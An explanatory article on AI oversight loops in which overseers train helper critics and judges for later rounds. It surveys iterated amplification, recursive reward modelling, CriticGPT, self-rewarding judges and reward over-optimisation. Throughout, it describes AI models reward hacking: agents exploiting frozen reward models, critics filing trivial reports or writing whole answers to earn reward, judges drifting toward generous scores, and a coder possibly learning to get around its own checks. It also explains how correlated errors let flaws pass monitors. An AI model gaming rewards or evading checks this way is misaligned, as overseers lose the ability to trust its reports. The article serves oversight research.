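# AI overseers that train their own helper models for later rounds of oversight

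## What it means for an overseer to train its own helpers

AI oversight means judging what an AI model does and acting on the verdict, for instance by rewarding the behaviour during training or by refusing to release the model. The *overseer*, which can be a person, another AI model, or both together, judges the *subject model*. In some oversight designs, the overseer also trains *helper models*, which are AI models that specialise in assisting it, for example by finding flaws or scoring answers. The overseer relies on these helpers when it judges a stronger subject model, and it uses their findings to train the next generation of helpers. A mistake by one generation can therefore end up in the training data of the next.

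### Why overseers want help

The usual methods for training chatbots assume that people can tell a good output from a bad one. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about work at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) described a point at which models' ability to produce output overtakes people's ability to supervise it. In programming, models may reach that point through volume alone. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that they trained a code reviewer at OpenAI because autonomous coding systems soon write more than people can check thoroughly.

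Volume is probably the easier half of the problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, separates "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus even though it is hard to write down what makes it one. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgment is systematically wrong, and hiring more people with the same blind spot won't fix it. Deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety is one of these tasks. The paper expects such research to become harder to judge as models improve, partly because the outputs grow more elaborate and partly because training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice but leaves the ones they don't.

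An AI assistant doesn't remove the human weakness either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied evaluators who knew that the model was usually but not always right, as is normal when checking a good model. They argue that an oversight method should have to do better than simply deferring to the model. Bridgers described a related problem, in which raters with an AI fact-checker can become more accurate on average but less accurate than they would have been alone when the fact-checker is wrong.

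The argument for using AI help anyway is that evaluating is easier than producing. A former OpenAI researcher's talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extends this to the helpers, arguing that helping to judge an answer is easier than writing one, so the help should in turn be easier to check. For example, finding a bug in a large program can take days, but confirming one that somebody has pointed out may take minutes. A post by a co-founder of the research organisation Transluce, *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, holds that most oversight tasks have this structure. A commenter on the post doubted that it covers the hard cases, such as cheating subtle enough to fool expert programmers. The author replied that such properties should reduce to simpler ones that someone can verify, a hope on which the loop depends heavily.

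### The loop

Suppose a company uses an AI model to write software. The overseer is a human code reviewer, who works with a bug-finder, a helper model that points out specific faults in the code. (A helper that does this is a *critic*. A *judge* scores or ranks outputs, and a *verifier* decides whether a piece of work is correct.) The loop then runs as follows:

1. The overseer and its current helpers judge subject model *n*. Here, the reviewer and the bug-finder go through the code that the present coding model has written.
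2. This work yields data. Each bug report leaves behind the code, the alleged fault and the reviewer's decision to accept or reject it.
3. The overseer trains new helpers on the data. A second bug-finder learns from the first one's accepted and rejected reports.
4. The overseer and the new helpers judge subject model *n* + 1. The company brings in a stronger coding model, and the second bug-finder goes through its code.

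One pass through these steps is a *round*. Recursive reward modelling, proposed in 2018, has this structure. So do plans to have AI do alignment research, with research agents instead of bug-finders.

An overseer may need to retrain a helper that still runs, because an unchanged helper can become less accurate as the models it judges change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied judges that were trained on answers from older, weaker models and then had to assess newer, stronger ones. The judges generally lost accuracy, and retraining on the stronger answers helped. A more ambitious reason to retrain is that helpers might improve each other, an idea the Transluce post describes as "data begets data". For example, a tool that draws out more odd behaviours from a model supplies more cases for a tool that explains them.

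If the first bug-finder and the reviewer both miss a certain kind of fault, the faulty code goes unreported and enters the training set as if it were good. The second bug-finder then learns to treat that kind of code as fine. More rounds don't correct this unless someone adds outside information.

### How a helper learns

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to suit the task. For a bug-finder, an example might be a piece of code with a correct description of its bugs.

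If another model produced the examples, the process is called *distillation*, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of another model or of a larger system. For example, a small, fast bug-finder could learn to give the answers that a slow bug-finder, a test suite and a human reviewer reached together. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) notes that the word also has a narrower technical sense, in which the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word instead of only from the finished text.

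*Reinforcement learning* trains a model without worked examples. The model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For code, the score can come from a program that runs it and checks whether it works. Where no such program exists, developers often use a *reward model*, which learns to predict how good an output is, typically from people's choices between two candidates. In the standard recipe that Lambert describes, developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally use reinforcement learning to raise the first model's scores. A reward model is thus already a helper, because it stands in for the human raters on outputs they never see.

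Choosing what to reward takes some thought, even for something as concrete as a bug report. Trębacz and colleagues wanted their reviewer to make the comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

A true but trivial comment can score below zero on this measure, since somebody has to stop and read it. For the automated checks it uses while training its code-writing models, OpenAI instead prioritizes catching as many errors as possible and tolerates false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one verifier for both jobs. In the example, a bug-finder that suits the company's reviewer may therefore be the wrong one for training its next coding model.

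### Prompting, training once and training in rounds

The simplest way to get an AI judge is to prompt a general-purpose model, for example by giving it some code and asking it to look for bugs. This requires no additional training, and the company can switch to a better model when one comes out. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) distinguishes prompted judges from fine-tuned judges that write an assessment, and from models that output only a score, as reward models usually do.

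Lambert thinks training a special helper generally isn't worth the trouble, except for tasks that depend on private information, because leading models already get extensive training as judges. The Transluce post disagrees. It argues that if overseers wait for general-purpose chatbots to become superhuman at oversight, they will get them only once AI is superhuman in general, which is too late. It proposes training assistants on large amounts of data specifically about oversight tasks, so that their skill at oversight can improve faster than their general ability. Whether that works outside a few favourable tasks is an empirical question, and the two positions are compatible if the answer differs from task to task.

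A developer can also train a helper once. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critics at OpenAI to describe problems in code. According to the former OpenAI researcher's talk, people deliberately inserted bugs into code and described them, so the knowledge of what was wrong came from those people. The judges that Singh and colleagues trained are a slightly mixed case, because they learned from explanations written by a teacher model, but answer keys determined which verdicts were right.

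An overseer trains its own helpers, in the sense that matters for the loop, only if the data or labels for a new helper come from earlier helpers. Repeated training is not enough. A company that trains a new bug-finder every year on bugs planted by people could delete last year's model and still train the next one. In the running example, the second bug-finder is trained on the first one's findings, so it could not be built without the first.

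Real systems can be borderline cases. Trębacz and colleagues tested a reviewer on bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had then confirmed. Such a test set doesn't directly train the new model, but it can influence which version the developers keep. Trębacz and colleagues point out that it also can't show whether the new reviewer's additional findings are correct unless people check those too.

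### Reward hacking and correlated errors

*Reward hacking* is scoring well on the measure used for training without doing what the measure was meant to capture. *Countdown-Code* (2026) illustrates this by training a model on a proxy reward and using a separate true reward only for measurement, so that hacking shows up as a gap between the two. Lambert describes the typical course, in which the training score keeps climbing while real quality rises for a time and then falls. Unlike an ordinary overfitted model, which memorises its examples and fails on new ones, a reward hacker may still score very well on new examples when judged by the proxy.

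If the company rewards its bug-finder for each report the reviewer accepts, the bug-finder might learn to file confident reports about trivial issues, which a tired reviewer accepts. These reports waste time in one round, then become training data for the next, where a new bug-finder learns from them what a bug looks like. The company also has no reliable score for every piece of code that would reveal the problem, since with one it would hardly need the bug-finder.

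*Correlated errors* are mistakes that several models make on the same cases. They matter because people tend to read agreement between two models as a sign that both are right. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the probability that both accept it is

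*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In a hypothetical test, two bug-finders check the same 1,000 faulty pieces of code. One misses 10% of them and the other misses 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both miss about 5 of the same pieces. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both miss about 25. In the worst case, the weaker bug-finder misses everything the better one misses, and 50 get past both. Each bug-finder's accuracy is the same in all three cases, so testing them separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

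There is reason to expect models to share mistakes even when they have never trained on each other's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they share a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) raises the concern that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The training loop is a further reason to expect shared mistakes, since a new helper has learned from the old one's verdicts. At OpenAI, the code writer and the code reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks, but concede that they have no clean way to measure this.

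Choosing a helper that is as different as possible from the overseer only partly solves the problem. Gorbett and colleagues stress that a less accurate model can cancel the benefit of a lower correlation in the formula above. The overseer must also decide whether to trust human or AI labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, whereas AI-made data has little noise and more bias. This would favour human labels, because noise averages out over many examples and bias doesn't. But the rule fits tasks that people can judge, and human labels are also biased on the hard, fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues have in mind.

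### Four questions for every case

Systems that train helpers in rounds differ a good deal in their details, and four questions bring out the differences that matter.

1. *What does the helper train on?* The second bug-finder trains on the first one's reports and the reviewer's decisions about them. It makes a difference whether the reviewer examined every report or only a sample, and whether the rejected ones stayed in the data.

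2. *What external check exists?* An external check is a source of correctness that the loop did not produce, such as expert labels, executed code or a formal proof checker. Running the program and watching it crash is one. The former OpenAI researcher's talk also lists paying more expert people for better labels and planting flaws on purpose, and it gives the limits of each. Some outcomes are too dangerous to try out, eventually no better experts are left to hire, and planted flaws are hard to make natural.

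3. *Who approves the helper?* Somebody decides that the second bug-finder is good enough to rely on. If the reviewer decides after seeing it work on code with known faults, the approval carries some independent weight. If the first bug-finder grades its successor, the approval inherits whatever the first one can't see.

4. *What passes to the next round?* Reports and labels do, by definition. The second bug-finder may also start from a copy of the first one's weights, and the company may keep the same test set or the same written instructions for reviewers. *Provenance* is the record of where a model came from: its starting weights, its training data, its code, and who or what built it. Without that record, a company that discovers a fault in the first bug-finder has no reliable way to work out which later models it affected.

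## The 2018 proposals: iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling

Two proposals from 2018 described using each trained model to help train the next one. Both concern tasks that a person can neither do nor judge alone. In iterated amplification, a person and several copies of a model solve a hard problem together, and the model then learns to reproduce their answer. In recursive reward modelling, trained models help a person judge the work of the next model. Neither proposal included a test on a realistic task. OpenAI's trained critic models of 2022 and 2024 were the first practical steps, but they implemented only part of this process.

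### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train models on tasks such as designing a transit system. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph, but nobody can reliably judge a transit plan by looking at it. Waiting to see how the plan works out would take about ten years per example. The paper's solution is to have a person break the task into easier parts.

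Iterated amplification requires that a person can divide a task into smaller parts and can do very small parts directly. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person can't manage every detail of the network's security, but can divide the problem into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. The person can also decide whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

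Call the human expert *H* and the model in training *X*. The cycle runs as follows:

1. *H* receives a question and asks a subquestion that would help to answer it. A copy of *X* answers. *H* asks another, and so on for a fixed number of times.
2. *H* reads the replies and answers the original question. *H* and the copies of *X* together form a composite system, written Amplifyᴴ(*X*).
3. *X* trains on the original question and the composite system's answer, so that it learns to give that answer directly.
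4. *H* starts again with the improved *X*, and the composite system can now answer harder questions.

At first *X* answers at random, so *H* has to answer without its help, and *X* learns to copy the simplest answers. *H* can then use *X*'s answers to work out slightly harder ones. If all goes well, *X* eventually approximates the answers of an exponentially large team of copies of *H*, although it may reach them in a different way. Step 3 is distillation, with the composite system as the teacher.

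Involving a person in every example would be slow, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model, *H*′, to imitate how *H* chooses subquestions and combines the replies. *H*′ is a helper model that stands in for the overseer and generates the training data for *X*. It needs constant retraining because *X* keeps changing and *H*′ has to respond to replies unlike those it has seen before.

Go programs such as AlphaZero improve through a similar cycle, but the rules of the game determine who won. Iterated amplification has no such outside standard. Whether a transit plan counts as good depends on how *H* weighs cost against coverage when combining the parts. *X* therefore also learns any bad habits *H* has and any mistakes *H*′ makes in imitating *H*.

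### What the toy experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five puzzles with known answers, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network. In the simplest, a permutation σ rearranges 64 items, and the task is to find where item *x* ends up after *k* rearrangements. When *k* is 8, *H* can halve the problem, since σ⁸(*x*) = σ⁴(σ⁴(*x*)). *H* asks *X* where *x* lands after four rearrangements, then where an item starting from that position lands after four more.

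In these experiments, *H* was a hand-written program that split each puzzle. *X* learned all five almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting program, depending on the puzzle. If that program stands for an expensive human expert, this is a large saving. But Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split realistic tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate how they do it.

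The puzzles also had an external check. When *H* asked for a basic fact, such as where σ sends a single item, it received the correct answer without going through *X*. Fewer facts of this kind are available for a transit plan. *H* could also return a question mark when the replies contradicted each other.

Even with these advantages, accuracy fell somewhat at each level. *X* was always less accurate than the composite system it imitated. The composite system was slightly less accurate on each level of questions than *X* was on the level below, because it needed several replies from *X* to all be correct.

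### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a different loop in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). It extends ordinary reward modelling by giving the user assistants to help evaluate results that are too complex to judge alone. The user trains the first agent without help. From then on, agent *k* − 1 helps the user evaluate agent *k*.

For example, suppose the user wants an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the user can also train these agents by reward modelling. But the list of jobs has to be complete. If nobody evaluates the dialogue, the novel-writing agent can write any dialogue at all. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose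 how to divide up the evaluation and another look for aspects it leaves out.

Leike gave a shorter example in a comment on *New safety research agenda* (2018), Vika's post announcing the proposal on the forum LessWrong. Agent A₁ proposes a plan, and agent A₂ names its largest weakness. The human decides whether this is a real weakness and how serious it is, then judges the plan on that basis alone.

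Suppose A₁ plans to move a hospital's patient records to a new system over a weekend. A₂ objects that the hospital couldn't recover the old records if the transfer failed. The human then only has to check whether a backup exists. If it does, the human rejects the objection and approves the plan.

Let φ(*x*, *y*) mean that plan *x* passes despite objection *y*. A₁ wins if φ(*x*, *y*) is true, and A₂ wins if it is false. A₁ therefore looks for a plan that survives every objection, and such a plan exists if ∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*) is true. The human sees only one objection, so passing it shows that the plan would survive the others only if A₂ has found the strongest one. If A₂ overlooks a fatal flaw, the plan passes and A₁ is trained to produce more plans like it. Christiano noted in the same discussion that the analogy with logic is loose, because real agents don't find the best move at each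 step.

Leike and colleagues also had evidence that a helper needs retraining. In experiments with Atari games, researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. If the user keeps giving feedback during training, the reward model can learn about such loopholes as the agent finds them.

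### Is evaluating easier than doing?

One of the proposal's two assumptions is that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues find this plausible because, given enough labelled examples, models have learned other concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They acknowledge that such models do poorly on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs designed to fool them.

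The other assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues point out that yes-or-no questions are an exception. If a model answers that a program has no security holes, the user can check this only by looking for holes, which is the original task. They propose asking for an explanation as well. This works well when the model answers that there is a hole, because it can show where. An explanation of why there are none has to rule out every kind of hole, and the user may not notice if one kind is missing.

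The recursion also requires that judging a critique be easier than writing one. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 people and multiple-choice exam questions. Some participants answered the questions directly, others compared two answers, and others compared two critiques of those answers. In mathematics, accuracy was 66% for answering directly, 83% for comparing answers and 91% for comparing critiques, while the time per question stayed at about 15 minutes.

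However, people at the later stages could draw on more previous work. When Wen and colleagues spent the same total effort on a majority vote among first-level critiques, the vote scored 87% in mathematics. In the two reading tests, it scored within a fraction of a point of the extra level of critique.

The results were also weaker when people supervised AI. On harder mathematics questions, participants scored 44% alone, 69% when critiquing a model's answers, 70% when judging its critiques and 66% one level further up. Wen and colleagues also found that AI models performed notably poorly at these higher levels, which is a problem if later rounds are supposed to rely on them.

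### How the two proposals relate

Leike said he wasn't entirely sure when asked whether the two proposals were the same, and he passed the question to Christiano. Christiano described iterated amplification as a general framework that alternates distillation with any procedure that makes an agent more capable. He said recursive reward modelling fits this framework, though he understood that it had been developed mostly independently.

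The main practical difference is that in iterated amplification's toy experiments, copies of *X* solve pieces of the task itself, while in recursive reward modelling the helpers divide up only the evaluation. The agent can then do the task by any method.

Both groups hoped for a safety argument that resembles a proof by induction. If the first agent is aligned (it acts as its user intends) and every step preserves alignment, all later agents are aligned too. Christiano expected either amplification or distillation to contain almost all of the difficulty. Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next, and suggested that groups of agents, or agents trained to look for errors, might reduce these mistakes.

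Wei Dai, another commenter, questioned the starting point, arguing that people judge well only in a limited range of situations and that a powerful AI could move its user outside that range. Leike agreed that this was important but considered it outside the proposal's scope. Dai replied that without an account of human error, it is hard even to define what it means to align an agent to a user.

### Reliability amplification

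Christiano had raised the problem of accumulating errors in 2016. If a decision depends on ten agents that each independently fail 1% of the time, at least one of them fails in 9.6% of decisions. He proposed a separate step, *reliability amplification*, which combines several unreliable copies of an agent to reduce the error rate.

In the basic version, three copies discuss a problem and each proposes an action. They vote on which proposals they approve of, and the system picks at random among the most approved. If each copy fails 1% of the time, at least two fail together in about 3 out of 10,000 cases. When one copy fails, the two good copies still have to recognise a good proposal. Christiano gave the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one. If the good copies can't agree, voting may not reduce the 1% error rate at all. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others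 could also sway the vote.

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, which is doubtful for copies of the same model. Suppose the model is wrong 90% of the time on one kind of question and always right on the rest. If one question in 90 is of that kind, the overall error rate is 1%. But a majority of three copies is wrong about 97% of the time on those questions, so voting makes things worse. Christiano treated inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

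### The first trained critics

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to find faults in summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Human labellers wrote critiques of model-written summaries, and a new model learned to write similar critiques. The team collected data in rounds because labellers needed the latest model's outputs to comment on. Humans still made the judgments in the training data, so the helper was not yet learning from an earlier helper's verdicts.

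In the main experiment, labellers listed as many faults as they could find. Those who also saw eight critiques from the model found about 50% more. Some of the extra faults might not have been real, so Saunders and colleagues also used summaries whose writers had deliberately included a subtle flaw. Labellers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers considered 71% of the critiques from assisted labellers valid, compared with 73% of those from unassisted labellers, so the help didn't noticeably lower the quality of the critiques.

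Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw to a person. They saw no clear sign that the gap between these abilities was smaller in larger models. A critic may therefore detect problems that never appear in the critique the overseer reads.

McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code in 2024 with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. To create training data, contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and they were supposed to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. For part of the data, that critic was an early version of CriticGPT, so an earlier helper influenced which bugs its successor trained on.

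The contractors then rated several critiques of the same code, and the critic learned from these ratings through a reward model. A version trained without the inserted bugs did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect it did worse because contractors agreed less often on which critique was better when they had no known bug to check the critiques against.

On code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors who reviewed the answer with its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, the rating was similarly low only 6% of the time. Some of this difference is probably because the first group included only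 answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than human reviewers did. Contractors working with it caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

McAleese and colleagues describe this as only the first step of recursive reward modelling. They didn't train a coding model on the assisted judgments to see whether it improved, because the comparison would have been too expensive. They warn that a critic could remove some human biases while adding consistent new ones, which might make the next model worse.

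OpenAI's later code reviewer has at least been tested in daily use. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers change their code after 52.7% of its comments. This shows that people find the comments useful, though they may also act on some that are wrong.

### Critics rewarded for better answers

Human critiques are expensive, so later researchers have often rewarded a critic according to how well a second model, the *actor*, revises its answer after reading the critique. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Critique-RL* that this reward alone produces poor critics. Critics rewarded according to whether the final answer was correct became too cautious and left mistakes in place, while those whose reward favoured correcting wrong answers became too aggressive and led the actor to abandon right ones.

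Xi and colleagues train the critic in two stages. It first learns to judge whether an answer is right, and training software checks its judgments against an answer key. In the second stage, it also earns a reward for successful revisions. The critic needs the answer key only during training. For one mid-sized model, they report a gain of 9.02% on familiar kinds of task and 5.70% on others.

A critic can also earn this kind of reward by solving the task itself instead of criticising. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), a small trained critic raised the success rate of a model of the same size by 25.31 percentage points on one question-answering benchmark, and it also helped larger models. But on tasks that a model can solve in one pass, the critic can learn to write out the whole solution for the other model to copy. This strategy earns the most reward, yet it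 gives an overseer a second answer to check instead of a specific flaw.

Whether a critic can help a model better than itself matters for overseeing stronger models. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, so the weaker model has to judge the answers. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires only a useful hint from the weaker model, such as that the answer ignores a condition.

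The first tests paired a small critic with a larger model, without training the larger model further. On difficult science questions, the critic raised the larger model's accuracy with one attempt only from 50.5% to 52.0%. With 16 attempts, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 83.8% to 90.4%. On a test of following instructions, accuracy with one attempt rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

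Jin and colleagues also reused critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. With 16 attempts, these critiques removed the benefit on the science questions. On the instruction-following test, the model still scored about ten points higher than it did without any critique, so much of the gain there may come just from having a chance to revise.

They then developed *on-policy critique distillation*, which trains the strong model to improve without needing the critic afterwards:

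1. The strong model answers a question, the weak critic comments, and the strong model revises its answer.
2. A filter keeps the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
3. The strong model, with the critique in view, acts as the teacher. The same model without the critique learns to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities on the original answer.
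4. The updated model produces new answers for the critic, and the process repeats.

Average accuracy on instruction following rose from 61.6% to as much as 68.7%. On 121 science questions kept out of training, average accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the end. The critic stays the same throughout, so the rounds improve the subject model but not its helper. Filtering also requires knowing which revised answers are correct, so the weak critic isn't the only source of supervision.

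*Co-evolving* methods try to train critics for open-ended writing, which has no answer key. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), one option is for a judge model to compare the answers before and after revision, giving 1 for an improvement, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the answer got worse. In another, the judge also reads the critique and assesses whether it identified a real weakness. Either way, the critic learns the judge's standard for improvement, including any consistent errors in it.

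## Judges trained on their own judgments

In 2024, researchers at Meta published three methods in which a language model judges answers and then trains on its own verdicts. People contributed some data at the start but didn't correct the verdicts from round to round. The models are now old, but the methods are still useful examples of a training loop that gets very little outside input.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

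A reward model usually stays fixed while another model trains on its scores, so the reward model's mistakes limit how much the other model can improve. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues tried to remove this limit by having one model both write the answers and judge them.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A model wrote the judging examples, and the team kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had. The loop then ran as follows:

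1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts, and the current model writes four answers to each.
2. The current model scores each answer out of five, adding points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the team averages the scores.
3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt form a pair.
4. The model trains on the pairs with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one and needs no separate reward model.
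5. The updated model writes and judges the answers in the next round.

After two rounds, the model won 20.4% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, up from 9.9%, as judged by GPT-4. It also improved slightly as a judge, agreeing with the human ranking of two answers 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%. But most of its improvement as a judge came before the loop began, when the human-filtered judging examples raised this figure from 65.1% to 78.7%.

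The average answer also became more than twice as long, which Yuan and colleagues note may explain part of the higher win rate. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, they too preferred the later models. They saw little improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning, and took this as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows. They expected the gains to level off eventually. They left reward hacking and safety for later work, although repeated training on a model's own outputs can weaken its safety behaviour.

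### Meta-Rewarding

Self-Rewarding trains the model on pairs of answers, so any improvement in its judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a *meta-judge*, which compares two judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. The same model writes the answers, judges them, and acts as the meta-judge.

The researchers first fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3 8B on the earlier project's judging examples. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each answer 11 times. For the answer whose scores varied most, the meta-judge compared the judgments in pairs, in both orders. The researchers converted the results into chess-style ratings and trained the model to prefer the top-rated judgment to the bottom-rated one. To counter the growth in answer length, they chose the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the winner.

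Over four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 25.5% to 39.4%. Self-Rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%. The judge's agreement with human rankings started at 63.2%, peaked at 66.6% after the second round and fell to 63.0% by the fourth. This test had only 190 prompts, so chance may explain some of the movement. The paper suggests that the judge had adapted to the model's own answers, which differed from the human-written answers in the test.

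The meta-judge increasingly preferred whichever judgment gave the higher score, choosing it 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. As a result, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. Nothing in the training loop had shown that generous judgments were more accurate. The meta-judge also increasingly favoured whichever judgment came first. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and used the last two to train the model's answers.

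Using an outside judge can give worse results, though. When the researchers used a larger, separately trained reward model to choose between answers, the win rate after one round was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for Meta-Rewarding. They suspect the outside model favoured long answers.

### Self-Taught Evaluators

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained only a judge, and they constructed pairs of answers so that they knew in advance which one should win:

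1. A model answers a real user's question.
2. The model then writes a similar question and a good answer to that one. If the user asked how to remove wine from a wool carpet, the altered question might be about a cotton shirt. Putting the item in the washing machine is good advice for the shirt and useless for the carpet.
3. The judge sees the user's question with both answers in random order and writes 15 judgments. If any of them picks the intended winner, the team keeps one of these for training. Otherwise it discards the pair.
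4. A fresh copy of Llama 3 70B trains on the judgments the team kept, and becomes the judge for the next round.

Each round starts from a fresh copy, so earlier judges influence later ones only through the training data. The intended winner also gives the loop a weak external check, because the way the team built the pair determines the right verdict, regardless of the judge's opinion.

After five rounds, the judge's score on RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, had risen from 75.4 to 88.3. The same procedure with human-labelled pairs reached 87.0. Two-thirds of the gain came in the first round, and the judge improved little on the conversations in MT-Bench, where its agreement with people rose from 77.8% to 78.9%.

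The table shows each model before the loop and after every round. The tests differ, so the methods can't be ranked by these numbers.

| Method and measure (%) | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding: wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 | | | |
| Self-Rewarding: judge agrees with people | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 | | | |
| Meta-Rewarding: wins, adjusted for length | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 | |
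| Meta-Rewarding: judge agrees with people | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 | |
| Self-Taught Evaluators: RewardBench | 75.4 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 88.3 |
| Self-Taught Evaluators: judge agrees with people on MT-Bench | 77.8 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 77.5 | 78.9 |

The constructed pairs train the judge to notice an answer to the wrong question, which is only one kind of bad answer. When Wang and colleagues instead asked a model to write a bad answer directly, the resulting judge scored 80.7 on RewardBench, compared with 83.8 for the judge trained on the constructed pairs. The team also discards pairs that the judge gets wrong every time, so the judge never trains on the cases where it most needs correction.

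### Reward over-optimisation

Over-optimising a reward model is a form of reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how it develops. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the true quality of each answer. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against each proxy, either with reinforcement learning or by generating *n* answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

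The gold score *R* depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point. Let *d* be the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the probabilities of its answers have changed. The curves that fitted the results were

best of *n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α represents the initial improvement and β how quickly the proxy's errors undo it. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, choosing the best of *n* answers would give its highest gold score at *d* = 2, and the whole improvement would be gone at *d* = 4. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. Training a proxy on four times as many comparisons also gave a substantial improvement, but training it four times on the same comparisons gave none.

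Even new comparisons have diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proved in a simplified model that the possible gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. The paper's experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fitted this formula closely. If the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, increasing it from a thousand to a million raises the possible gain by only about 41%. Allowing *K* to grow much faster than log *M* risks over-optimisation.

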